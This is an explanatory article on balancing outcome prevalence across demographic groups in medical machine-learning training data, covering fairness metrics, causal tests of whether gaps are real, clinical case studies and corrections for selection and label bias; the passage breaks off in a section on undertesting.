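# Balancing outcome prevalence across demographic groups in training data: when it is justified, and what it does to calibration and accuracy

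## What it means to balance outcome prevalence across groups

Prevalence balancing adjusts a predictive model's training data so that the outcome the model predicts, such as a disease or a loan default, is equally common in every demographic group. The share of a group that has the outcome is its outcome prevalence, and the difference between two groups' shares is the prevalence gap. Developers close the gap by resampling the records or giving some more weight than others, and then train the model as usual. Some gaps are real, and others come from how people collected or labelled the records. This distinction matters a great deal in deciding whether to close a gap.

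"Balancing" is a slippery word, since papers use it for at least three operations and only one of them closes the gap. Take 1,000 invented patient records from two groups:

| | Cases | Non-cases | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 180 | 420 | 600 | 30% |
| Group B | 20 | 380 | 400 | 5% |
| Both | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

Class balancing makes cases and non-cases equally common overall, which a developer could do here by randomly dropping three quarters of the non-cases. Group-size balancing gives each group the same number of records, for instance by randomly dropping 200 of group A's. Prevalence balancing gives every group the same prevalence, here the overall 20%. One way to do this is to weight each combination of group and outcome by the number of records it would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the number it actually has. Each case in group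 B then gets a weight of 4, and each case in group A gets a weight of 2/3.

| Operation | Group A, cases / non-cases | Group B, cases / non-cases | Prevalence, A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 / 420 | 20 / 380 | 30% and 5% | 25 points |
| Class balancing | 180 / 105 | 20 / 95 | 63% and 17% | 46 points |
| Group-size balancing | 120 / 280 | 20 / 380 | 30% and 5% | 25 points |
| Prevalence balancing | 120 / 480 | 80 / 320 | 20% and 20% | 0 |

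Class balancing widens the gap in prevalence in this example, because it multiplies the odds of disease by four in both groups and leaves the ratio between those odds unchanged. It also raises group A's share of the records from 60% to 71%. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) works out when this side effect occurs. In one of its examples, class balancing raises a group's share of the records from half to two thirds.

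Group and outcome are statistically independent when a person's group carries no information about the outcome. In a table like this one, each cell's share of the records then equals its row's share times its column's share. After prevalence balancing, group A has 60% of the records, cases make up 20%, and cases from group A make up 12%, which is the product of the two. The shares do not match in the original records (18% against a product of 12%), the class-balanced records (45% against 36%), or the records with equal group sizes (15% against 9%). Schrouff and colleagues make the same point in general terms and call the operation that does produce independence joint balancing. A stricter variant makes all four cells equal in size, which also balances classes and group sizes. Doing that by discarding records would leave 80 of these 1,000.

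### Why a model learns the gap

Standard training fits a model to minimize its average error on the data as collected. Suppose the only clinical sign available to the model is a shadow on a scan, which appears in 70% of cases and 10% of non-cases in both groups. Of the 1,000 people, 220 have the shadow and 140 of those are cases, so a model using only the shadow should assign a risk of 64% to everyone who has one. If the scan also reveals the group, the model should instead assign people with a shadow a risk of 75% in group A, where 126 of 168 are cases, and 27% in group B, where 14 of 52 are cases.

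Scores that follow these group-specific figures predict outcomes better. If the hospital treats every score above 50% as positive, wrong calls fall from 140 to 116 per 1,000 people, and training that minimises average error will push the model towards such scores. But nobody in group B scores above 27%, so the model misses all 20 of that group's cases.

Leaving the group out of the inputs does not reliably prevent this. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attribute the problem to "redundant encodings", meaning other features that reveal the group. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees with and without the sensitive attribute and compared how often each group received the favourable prediction. On US census data, where the favourable prediction was a high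 income, men's rate exceeded women's by 16.48 percentage points with the sex column and by 16.65 without it. On Dutch census data, removing the column reduced the difference from 34.91 points to 17.92.

Models can also infer a patient's demographic group from images. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, trained models to predict patients' demographics from 1.3 million tissue slides. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for self-reported race. Scores varied widely by organ. For sex, the models scored 0.97 on stomach tissue and 0.59 on pancreas tissue.

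As Chen and colleagues point out, none of this proves that a diagnostic model uses the group. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) makes the same point about chest X-rays, from which networks can infer race even when clinicians cannot. It cites evidence that single-disease diagnostic models encode race about as much as a general-purpose image network does, which suggests that the diagnostic models rely on race little, if at all.

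Studies that train models on data with a gap in prevalence between groups give more direct evidence of harm. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* reports that networks could identify patients' sex from photoacoustic images of the calf, and that diagnostic models did significantly worse after training on data in which disease prevalence differed by sex. Schrouff and colleagues found something similar in CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs in which about 7% of the men are blond, compared with half of everyone else. A network trained on the original pictures to predict hair colour was 79% accurate on test pictures without this gap, but only 31% accurate in the group where it did worst.

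### The measures, on the same 1,000 people

The two versions of the invented model, one that ignores the group and one that uses it, illustrate the measures that matter for judging a balanced model. As before, a score above 50% counts as a positive call.

| | Ignores group: A | Ignores group: B | Uses group: A | Uses group: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk with a shadow | 64% | 64% | 75% | 27% |
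| Actual share of cases among them | 75% | 27% | 75% | 27% |
| AUROC within the group | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Share receiving a positive call | 28% | 13% | 28% | 0% |
| Average score among cases | 47% | 47% | 56% | 19% |
| Average score among non-cases | 13% | 13% | 19% | 4% |

Calibration within groups means that, in each group, a share r of the people with a predicted risk of r have the outcome. The version that uses the group meets this standard, but the version that ignores it does not, because among the people it scores at 64%, 75% of those in group A and 27% of those in group B have the outcome. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain that this is a problem in practice because a decision-maker who knows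 that the same score means different things in two groups has an incentive to treat their members differently.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a random case above a random non-case, with ties counting as half. Here it is 0.80 within each group for both versions of the model. AUROC measures ranking, not calibration, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Pooling the groups can also make a model look better at ranking patients than it is within either group. Over all 1,000 people, the version that uses the group has an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.80 for the other, and the whole gain comes from scoring group A higher than group B.

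The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the model misses, and it depends on the threshold. At a 50% threshold, the version that uses group membership misses 30% of group A's cases and every case in group B. At 20%, both versions flag the same people.

Real models can also rank patients similarly well across groups while their error rates differ. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals and found no significant difference in AUROC between races at either hospital. Yet at one hospital, the false positive rate (the share of non-cases that the model flags) differed significantly by race in 107 of the models, typically by 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. The study could have missed modest differences in AUROC, since a gap at that hospital typically had to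 reach about 0.08 to be significant.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive calls in all groups. Both versions fail it, since one flags 28% of group A and 13% of group B, and the other flags 28% and 0%. A perfect model would also fail, because it would flag 30% of group A and 5% of group B. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason, and also because a lender could satisfy it by choosing qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages matched.

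They propose two alternatives that take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates (one minus the false negative rate), and equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. The version that ignores the group satisfies both, since it flags 70% of cases and 10% of non-cases in each group, while the version that uses the group satisfies neither. In an example from *Fairness Metrics* (2020), two groups have true positive rates of 0.7 and 0.4 and false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4. Raising the second group's true positive rate to 0.7 would achieve equal opportunity but not equalised odds, because the false positive rates would still differ.

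### A conflict that no model can escape

The version that ignores the group gives cases the same average score in A and B, and likewise non-cases, but it is miscalibrated. The version that uses the group is calibrated, but its average scores for cases and for non-cases differ between A and B. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for any method of computing scores, calibration within groups, equal average scores among cases and equal average scores among non-cases can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal prevalence. Settling for approximate versions does not help much, because a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the data are close to one of those two special cases.

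Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely US criminal defendants are to reoffend. Its critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders answered that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, which is compatible with the critics' finding.

Prevalence balancing equalizes prevalence only in the training data. It doesn't change any gap in the deployment population, the people who will receive the model's predictions, so the conflict remains.

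### Where the method came from

Balancing outcome prevalence grew out of work on discrimination, and it carries over the assumption that differences between groups in the records reflect bias. Kamiran and Calders wanted to train models on records of decisions that they took to be biased. In their leading scenario, an employment bureau trains a matching model on past hires by companies that systematically favoured white men for senior positions. A model that predicts those hires accurately has also learned the favouritism. In their worked example, four out of five male job applicants and two out of five female applicants succeed, and they count the whole 40-point difference as discrimination. Their remedy, reweighing, weights the records so that the difference disappears while the overall success rate stays at 60%. They wanted to preserve that rate because jobs, loans and university places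 are limited.

Kamiran and Calders describe two further scenarios. In one, researchers survey hospital patients and one of them diagnoses anxiety more readily than the rest, so his region looks more anxious than it is. In the other, a bank uses ethnicity as a proxy for whether a borrower's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss, which the bank cannot observe. Kamiran and Calders accept that this second pattern is real and that using it would make the bank's predictions more accurate, but they object that acting on it is unethical and illegal. In every scenario, they assume that the model should not reproduce the gap, whether or not the gap is real.

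In medicine, that assumption needs to be justified. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) observes that reweighing implicitly enforces demographic parity, even when developers use it to reduce differences in error rates. The paper also notes that demographic parity is not always a suitable goal where incidence truly differs between groups, as it does for breast cancer in women and men.

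### Too few records is a separate problem

A model can also perform poorly for a group because the training data contain too few of its members, even when outcome prevalence is the same across groups. The standard demonstration is *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), in which Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to recognise 14 chest diseases from X-rays. They varied the share of women in the training data from none to all and tested each network on men and women separately. Performance fell for whichever sex was underrepresented, and the drop was significant even at a 25%/75% split. A network trained on an even mix did about as well on each sex as one trained only on that sex.

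The male and female sets in these experiments contained equal numbers of cases of each disease, so prevalence balancing would have had almost nothing to correct. The relevant remedy was to balance group sizes or collect more records.

Training on equal numbers of people from each group is only a partial remedy. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated an earlier experiment with one X-ray per patient and found that, for collapsed lungs in one dataset, the model did better on men even when it had trained only on women. In a second dataset it did better on women, which suggests that the gap depends on something in the datasets themselves. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained image encoders on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category, and the median race difference in false positive rates was 0.096, against 0.089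 with the natural mix. They balanced only the pretraining data, so the classifiers on top still learned from the original mix. In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, training on equal numbers of men and women cut accuracy from 84% to 76% for heart failure and raised it from 86% to 88% for coronary artery disease.

Prevalence balancing cannot make up for missing records either. Group B's 20 cases count as 80 in the balanced version of the invented data, but the model still has only 20 people to learn from about what the disease looks like in that group.

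## How to establish that a prevalence gap is real

A developer who finds a disease six times as often in one group's records as in another's needs to know why before deciding whether to balance the data. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds of cause. One group may have more of the disease, the disease may look different in each group, or the people or software labelling the records may apply different standards to each.

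Their baseline is a dataset with none of these differences. In such data, once a model has accounted for the signs of disease in an image, features that reveal the patient's group don't improve the prediction. Formally, P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z), where Y is the label, X_Z is the signs of disease and X_A is the features that reveal the group. The data on the 1,000 invented patients don't meet this condition, because patients with a shadow on the scan have a 75% risk in group A and a 27% risk in group B.

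A causal path from the group to the disease, to its signs or to the label will break the condition, and a rule about who enters the dataset can also break it. For each kind of difference, Jones and colleagues give one example that they think a model should learn from and one that they think it should not.

| What differs between groups | A model should use it | A model should not use it |
|---|---|---|
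| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease becomes more common with age | Unequal access to dermatologists skews how often each racial group's biopsies show disease |
| Presentation | Breast density changes how breast cancer looks in women and men | Referral policies send patients in different places for ultrasound at different stages of disease |
| Labelling | Doctors consider age when deciding whether a scan shows osteoporosis | Software extracts labels from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in one language |

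### Why the records cannot settle the question

Jones and colleagues argue that the observed data alone are not enough to distinguish the causal structures of the two examples in each row. For example, among the invented patients, group B's records contain 20 cases and 380 non-cases. One possibility is that 5% of group B has the disease and the clinic scans a representative sample. Another is that 30% has it, as in group A, but ill people in group B are only about an eighth as likely to be scanned as healthy ones. Both explanations predict these counts, with a shadow in 70% of the cases and 10% of the non-cases.

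Which explanation is correct matters a great deal if the model will screen all of group B. Someone in group B with a shadow has a 27% risk under the first explanation and a 75% risk, the same as in group A, under the second.

Records sometimes contain hints of missed cases, for example when people who were ill did reach the scanner but were labelled healthy. If 30% of the 400 people in group B were ill, 100 of the 380 recorded non-cases would be missed cases, and the shadow would appear in about 26% of the recorded non-cases instead of 10%. But this reasoning only works if the disease looks the same in both groups, which is a causal assumption that the records cannot confirm.

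### The persistence test

Jones and colleagues suggest deciding which differences a model should learn from by imagining a deployment setting free of bias and asking whether the causal pathway behind each difference would still exist there. Older people would still develop Alzheimer's disease more often, so a model should use age. If an old labelling policy left one group underdiagnosed, and the clinics that will use the model have dropped it, the model should not reproduce the policy's effects.

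They call this a simplistic guide, and it has two serious limits. It sorts causes that someone has already identified, so it doesn't help a developer who has no idea why group B has fewer cases. It also confuses whether the gap will persist with whether it would persist in a fair world. In the skin biopsy example, if the model will serve the same clinic and access to care has not improved, the gap will persist among its patients, even though it would disappear if access were equal.

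In their checklist, they also ask whether a known biological mechanism explains the difference and whether a medical ethicist would consider it appropriate to use information about the group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, leave it to an expert in the relevant field to judge each pathway. They also argue that every method of reducing bias depends on such a judgement, so a developer who balances the data without asking has still made one.

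### Checks against outside evidence

Five checks can narrow down the cause. They run roughly from the cheapest to the most laborious.

| Check | Result that suggests a real gap | Result that suggests an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Population registries and surveys | The population shows a gap of similar size | The population shows no gap, or a very different one |
| Screening and testing rates | Doctors test both groups about equally often | Doctors test the group with more recorded cases more often |
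| Severity at diagnosis | The gap is similar for mild disease, severe disease and deaths | The gap lies mostly in mild disease, or one group's cases are unusually advanced |
| Re-reading a sample of labels | Errors are equally common in both groups and run in the same direction | Errors are more common in one group, or run in opposite directions |
| Comparison across sites | The gap is similar at sites with different referral and labelling habits | The gap shrinks, grows or reverses from site to site |

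Registries count diagnoses, so if doctors everywhere overlook a disease in one group, the registry will show the same false gap as the training data. A study in which researchers examine everyone in a sample, including people who never sought care, is much better evidence.

Unusually advanced disease in one group suggests that the dataset is missing that group's milder cases. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, note that groups with poor access to care tend to seek help later, and they recommend recording how severe a disease is as well as whether it is present. They also warn that severe disease can be easier to detect, so a model may score well on a group because the group's mild cases are missing.

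The people who re-read labels should not know the patient's group or the original label. They also need to re-read recorded non-cases, because any missed cases will be among them. If 100 of group B's 380 recorded non-cases were ill, re-reading a random sample of 50 non-cases from that group should find about 13 ill patients.

Re-reading scans cannot reveal patients who were never scanned, though, or correct a label that records a decision instead of a disease. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, give the example of a model that learns to predict admission to intensive care. If a hospital admits one group less readily than another, the labels can accurately record who was admitted and still be a poor guide to who needed intensive care.

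### Thyroid cancer, where most of the gap comes from testing

Thyroid cancer shows why one check is not enough. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* estimates that US doctors will diagnose it in 32,000 women and 13,240 men in 2026. A developer who checked only cancer registries would conclude that the sex gap is real.

Adjusting for risk factors would not change that conclusion. In *Sex differences in cancer incidence*, Khan, Papier and colleagues (2025) followed 470,771 British volunteers for an average of 10.5 years. After adjustment for age, region and deprivation, men developed thyroid cancer at 43% of women's rate. Further adjustment for height, weight, smoking, goitre and other factors lowered that figure to 36%. But none of these adjustments accounts for how often doctors look for the disease in each sex.

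In *Evaluation of Gender Inequity in Thyroid Cancer Diagnosis*, LeClair, Bell and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that women use health care more than men do, and that general practitioners are more likely to refer women for thyroid ultrasound over vague complaints such as fatigue. More scans mean more chances to find small tumours that would never have caused trouble.

The pattern by severity also suggests that the sex gap in thyroid cancer diagnoses partly reflects differences in detection. LeClair and colleagues found that, by 2017, doctors were diagnosing papillary cancers up to 2 cm across 4.39 times as often in women as in men, up from 3.5 times in the mid-1980s, before thyroid ultrasound became routine. Papillary cancer is the most common type. For the deadliest types, the ratio was close to 1, and women and men died of thyroid cancer at almost the same rate.

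The most direct evidence comes from autopsies. LeClair and colleagues pooled eight studies in which pathologists examined the whole thyroid glands of 2,302 people with no known thyroid disease. They found papillary cancer in 14.0% of the women and 10.8% of the men. In the pooled within-study comparison, women's odds of having it were 1.07 times men's (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.42). This range is consistent with a modest real difference, but not a fourfold one.

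Among larger or more advanced papillary cancers, women's rate of diagnosis was still 2.41 times men's, so part of the gap may be real, or frequent testing may catch some of those tumours too. Men's diagnoses are also not a reliable standard for comparison. *Overdiagnosis of Papillary Thyroid Cancer* estimates from a simulation that 63% to 90% of men's diagnoses between 1991 and 2019, and 75% to 95% of women's, made no difference to mortality.

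Whether there is a gap depends on the outcome the model predicts. Women receive more thyroid cancer diagnoses than men, and a model that forecasts diagnoses for a hospital's budget should reflect this. But a model meant to find dangerous cancers should not learn from those diagnoses that women have several times men's risk.

### Two gaps that pass the checks

Registered breast cancer rates also differ by sex, and doctors screen women for it far more than men. But the pattern in deaths is very different.

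| US estimates for 2026 | Women | Men | Women per man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid cancer, new cases | 32,000 | 13,240 | 2.4 |
| Thyroid cancer, deaths | 1,220 | 1,100 | 1.1 |
| Breast cancer, new cases | 321,910 | 2,670 | 121 |
| Breast cancer, deaths | 42,140 | 530 | 80 |

These figures come from the American Cancer Society, which notes that changes in detection affect death rates less than diagnoses. Screening may explain some of the difference between 121 and 80, but it cannot explain why 80 times as many women as men die. In the British cohort, Khan and colleagues counted 8,737 breast cancers in women and 55 in men, and men's rate was 0.5% of women's after adjustment for other risk factors.

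The difference in breast cancer rates between men and women also has a plausible mechanism. Susan G. Komen, a US breast cancer charity, explains that hormones stop breast development in boys at puberty, leaving men with undeveloped milk ducts and usually no lobules, the glands that produce milk. The charity puts the lifetime risk of breast cancer at about 1 in 8 for US women and 1 in 1,000 for US men.

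The link between age and Alzheimer's disease is just as well established. The Alzheimer's Association estimates in its 2026 *Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* that 5.2% of Americans aged 65 to 74 have Alzheimer's dementia, as do 13.8% of those aged 75 to 84 and 35.8% of those aged 85 or over. The estimates come from a Chicago study whose researchers examined participants at regular intervals, so they do not depend on who saw a doctor. The rate of new cases also rises with age. In 2011, the latest year for which the study has published incidence, 0.4% of the youngest group developed the dementia, compared with 3.2% of the middle group and 7.6% of the oldest. A separate study in Seattle found similar rates.

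Among Americans aged 65 or over, 13% of women and 10% of men have Alzheimer's dementia. This difference is real, but most US studies have found no meaningful difference in how often women and men of the same age develop it. Women live longer, so more of them reach the ages at which it is common. A developer should therefore compare the sexes within age bands to avoid mistaking an effect of age for an effect of sex.

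### When the definition of the disease creates the gap

A gap can also appear because the definition of a disease does not account for body size. Radiologists often judge whether a heart is enlarged by dividing its width on a chest X-ray by the chest's inner width. The usual limit is 50% for both sexes.

Brakohiapa, Botwe and colleagues (2017), in *Radiographic determination of cardiomegaly using cardiothoracic ratio and transverse cardiac diameter*, measured the cardiothoracic ratio in 1,047 Ghanaian adults with no known heart disease who were having job, college or visa medicals. At ages 21 to 40, the average was 46.4% in both sexes. At ages 41 to 60, it was 50.9% in women and 47.2% in men, so the average healthy woman in that age band was over the limit. The women's ratio was higher because their chests were about 10% narrower than the men's, while their hearts were only about 3% narrower.

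Brakohiapa and colleagues do not give the share of people above each limit, but we can estimate it from their averages and standard deviations if the ratios follow a bell curve.

| Limit for an "enlarged" heart, ages 41 to 60 | Healthy women over it | Healthy men over it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for both sexes | 59% | 22% | 37 points |
| 55% for both sexes | 14% | 2% | 12 points |
| 57.2% for women, 53.3% for men | 5% | 5% | 0 |

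With the usual limit, a dataset of healthy people would have a prevalence gap of 37 points. Raising the limit to 55%, which Brakohiapa and colleagues report as the upper limit in a British study, would remove about two thirds of the gap. Applying separate limits for each sex to the same X-rays would remove it altogether.

Using heart weight instead of a ratio reverses the problem, because men's hearts are heavier. *Post-mortem cardiomegaly descriptor* compares 373 people whom US medical examiners recorded as having an enlarged heart with 698 others. The men's hearts that examiners considered normal weighed 418 g on average, about the same as the women's hearts they considered enlarged (430 g). The examiners had evidently applied a different standard to each sex. With a single limit of 420 g, they would have called about half of the normal male hearts enlarged and missed about 45% of the enlarged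 female ones, assuming the weights follow a bell curve.

Other heart diagnoses still use one limit for everyone. According to *Sex Matters*, doctors diagnose hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, when the wall of the ventricle exceeds 15 mm in either sex, and they find it in three men for every two women. Some of that difference may be real. But a wall that is unusually thick for a small heart can measure less than 15 mm, so the ratio alone does not show that men are more prone to the disease.

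Machine-learning studies have adopted these conventions. *Comparative Evaluation of Feature Selection Strategies for ICU Mortality Prediction*, for instance, treats a heart-to-chest ratio above 0.50 as a sign of an enlarged heart, but cautions that its measurements are not definitive diagnoses.

Prevalence balancing would be the wrong remedy here. It would make the label "enlarged" equally common in both sexes, but many of the women with that label would still be healthy, and the model would still learn to label hearts like theirs as enlarged. The developer needs to fix the definition and relabel the data before checking whether a gap remains.

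### Testing a biological explanation

Biological explanations are easy to propose and easy to accept without testing because they sound plausible. Weng and colleagues tested one that several researchers had suggested, that chest X-ray models do worse on women because breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed. Their test addressed a gap in how well a model ranks patients of each sex, but the same kind of test works for gaps in disease prevalence.

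To remove the supposed cause of the gap, Weng and colleagues cropped the lower two fifths of every X-ray, leaving only the part above the breasts, and retrained the models. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained.

The sex gap for collapsed lungs also reversed between their two datasets, which counts against anatomy as the cause, since anatomy should put the same sex at a disadvantage everywhere. Models showed large gaps only when tested on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, whichever dataset they were trained on, which suggests that the problem lies in those X-rays or their labels. When a patient had several X-rays, choosing one with a positive label instead of one at random improved the results considerably. The researchers take this as independent evidence of labelling errors, with many "no finding" labels being wrong.

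The cropping test is inconclusive because it removed the lower lungs as well as the breasts. Ferrante and Echeveste still list breast shadows as a possible reason that diagnosis is harder in women, though they cite Weng and colleagues as evidence against that explanation. The reversal between datasets is stronger evidence against it.

### Real gaps with unjust causes

The hardest gaps to judge are real differences in disease that grew out of unequal living conditions. In the Chicago dementia study, 19% of Black adults aged 65 or over had Alzheimer's dementia, against 14% of Hispanic adults and 10% of White adults. Most other studies also find dementia about twice as common in Black older adults as in White ones, but results for Hispanic adults are mixed. The Alzheimer's Association attributes these large differences mainly to life experiences, socioeconomic conditions, and illnesses such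 as diabetes and heart disease, and reports that genetic factors do not explain them. In many studies, the difference in risk disappears once researchers adjust for health and socioeconomic factors.

Medical records make this gap look smaller than it is. Among people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, doctors have diagnosed some form of dementia in 13.8% of Black adults, 12.2% of Hispanic adults and 10.3% of White adults. The difference between Black and White adults is 3.5 percentage points when researchers count diagnoses, but 9 points in the Chicago figures, where researchers examined people. This comparison is rough because the Chicago figures may not hold for the whole country. The Association also cites direct evidence that doctors miss or delay the diagnosis more often in Black and Hispanic patients.

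Balancing prevalence would reduce those 3.5 points to zero and take the data further from the truth, because the patients are ill however unjust the causes. The model would then tend to give Black patients lower risk scores, which can mean fewer referrals when doctors already overlook dementia in this group.

The persistence test does not resolve this case, because the gap will still be there in next year's clinic, but most of it would probably disappear in a society without these inequalities. A developer who takes "free of bias" to mean a just society would therefore class the pathway as unfair. Jones and colleagues favour measures such as demographic parity for unfair pathways, reasoning that a model's accuracy on biased data is weak evidence of how it would perform without the bias.

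That reasoning is strongest where the records misrepresent who is ill, as in their example of unequal access to dermatologists, but it can also apply where the gap is real. A model that scores people partly by race treats each person as having some of their group's average history, even if they never had high blood pressure or lived in a poor neighbourhood. Where a high score harms people, accuracy can also add to the original injustice. If past discrimination left a group poorer and more likely to default, a lender with an accurate model will refuse more of the group's members, making it harder for them to catch up. It can therefore be wrong to act on a real pattern, as in Kamiran and Calders's mortgage example.

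Whether to override a real gap therefore depends largely on what a high score leads to. In dementia screening it usually leads to an assessment, so lowering the scores of the group with the most disease means fewer of its members are assessed. But if a hospital rations a scarce treatment by predicted survival, an accurate model will lead it to turn away more patients from groups whose health has suffered from poverty. The case for overriding the gap is much stronger there, although the hospital could also change its rationing rule and leave the predictions alone.

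Developers can sometimes avoid the choice by measuring the causes directly. A dementia model that includes blood pressure, diabetes, education and neighbourhood deprivation can give high scores to people with those risk factors, whatever their race. If the studies that adjust for such factors are right, race should then add little to the prediction. But few hospital records cover a patient's schooling or childhood, and images contain even less of that history.

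Dementia records also contain both a real prevalence gap and missed diagnoses, which shift the recorded gap in opposite directions. Jones and colleagues knew of no image analysis method that could preserve one kind of difference while correcting the other. For now, a developer would have to find the missed cases first and then leave the remaining gap in place.

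## Gaps created by collection and labelling, and which of them balancing repairs

Balancing changes how much each record counts. It can't correct a wrong label or add a patient who never reached the clinic, so whether it repairs a false gap depends on how the gap arose.

### When healthy people are missing

Selection bias is distortion that arises because entry into the dataset depends on group, outcome or both. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a true disease prevalence of 10%. The dataset includes everyone who is ill and all the healthy members of group B, but only half of group A's healthy members. Group A's records then contain 100 cases and 450 non-cases, so the disease appears to affect 18.2% of the group.

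| | A, cases / non-cases | B, cases / non-cases | Prevalence, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 100 / 900 | 100 / 900 | 10% and 10% |
| Records | 100 / 450 | 100 / 900 | 18.2% and 10% |
| A weighted back to 10% | 100 / 900 | 100 / 900 | 10% and 10% |
| Both weighted to the pooled prevalence | 71 / 479 | 129 / 871 | 12.9% and 12.9% |

A model trained on the raw records will estimate twice the true odds of disease for everyone in group A, so someone with a true risk of 50% will get a score of 67%. Counting each of the group's recorded healthy people twice fully corrects this, as long as they resemble the healthy people missing from the dataset.

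Weighting both groups to the pooled prevalence of 12.9% (200 cases in 1,550 records) closes the gap between them but leaves both at the wrong level. Someone in either group with a true risk of 50% now gets a predicted risk of 57%, even though group B's records were accurate to begin with. Besides knowing that prevalence is equal in the two groups, the developer therefore needs an outside estimate of it.

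The repair also fails if symptoms affect which healthy people enter the dataset. Suppose that 70% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a cough. All 90 healthy people in group A who have a cough come to the clinic, but only 360 of the 810 without one do. The records again show 100 cases and 450 non-cases, but 20% of the recorded non-cases have a cough, compared with 10% of all healthy people. Counting the non-cases twice gives people with a cough an estimated risk of 28%. Their true risk is 44%, which the raw records would have shown because everyone with a cough came to the clinic. For people without a cough, weighting improves the estimate from 7.7% to 4.0%, against a true risk of 3.6%.

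Jones and colleagues consider resampling theoretically sound for their example of unequal access to dermatologists, which is right if poor access keeps people away regardless of how their skin looks. But people with an alarming mole are likely to try harder to see a specialist, so a developer should check how severe the recorded cases are before relying on reweighting.

### When ill people are labelled healthy

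Suppose that the true prevalence is 20% in both groups and the dataset includes everyone, but doctors miss 40% of group A's cases at random. Of 1,000 people in group A, 200 are ill but only 120 are diagnosed, so the group's recorded prevalence is 12%. This is label bias, meaning that recorded outcomes are wrong more often, or in a different direction, in one group than in another.

Weighting group A to 20% restores the share of cases in the training data. Each recorded case counts as 1.67 and each recorded non-case as 0.91. But among 100 people in group A whose symptoms imply a 90% risk, 90 are ill and only 54 have a diagnosis. After weighting, the 54 count as 90. The other 36 ill people still count as negatives, and together with the 10 healthy people they have a weight of about 42. The model therefore learns a risk of 90 out of 132, or 68%, for people with these symptoms.

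In general, a true risk of p becomes 1.1p / (1 + 0.5p).

| True risk in group A | No correction | Weighted to 20% | Uncorrected score divided by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 20% | 12% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 30% | 44% | 50% |
| 90% | 54% | 68% | 90% |
| 100% | 60% | 73% | 100% |

The weighted scores are slightly too high for people at low risk and much too low for people at high risk. The average score across group A is also below 20% unless everyone in the group has the same risk. The order of patients within the group does not change, so the AUROC for group A alone would not change either. But someone in group A with a 90% risk would now rank below someone in group B with a 70% risk.

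Ionescu and colleagues write that reweighting may partially correct a group's scores when its cases are under-recorded. In this example, weighting to the true prevalence recovers 14 of the 36 missing points. Weighting to the pooled prevalence (16% if the groups are the same size) recovers only 8, and it lowers the score of an equally ill person in group B from 90% to 87%.

Dividing by the detection rate works much better here. Doctors find 60% of group A's cases, so a developer can train on the unweighted data and divide the group's scores by 0.6. This works only if doctors miss cases at random and never diagnose a healthy person, and if the developer knows the detection rate. If the developer thought the rate was 50%, a score of 54% would become 108%, which is impossible for a probability.

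Correcting the labels doesn't require cases to be missed at random, but someone has to re-examine patients. Only 80 of group A's 880 recorded non-cases are ill, about one in 11. But among people whose symptoms imply a 90% risk, 36 of the 46 recorded non-cases are ill, so re-examining the people with the highest scores first would find missed cases much faster.

### Tests that nobody ordered

Many missed cases are patients whom nobody tested. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that developers often label untested patients as healthy, for instance when building models to predict sepsis. They define undertesting as testing one group less often than another among patients at equal risk. Overall testing rates can differ without undertesting, since doctors may test a higher-risk group more often. Undertesting creates no false labels if the untested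 patients were healthy.

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct measurements. It compares emergency visits by Black and White patients at two US teaching hospitals, matched on age, sex, main complaint and the urgency score a nurse assigned on arrival. These are the results for the Boston hospital, and those in Michigan were similar.

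| Share of visits with the test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count, before matching | 69.6% | 60.5% |
| Complete blood count, after matching | 63.0% | 61.3% |
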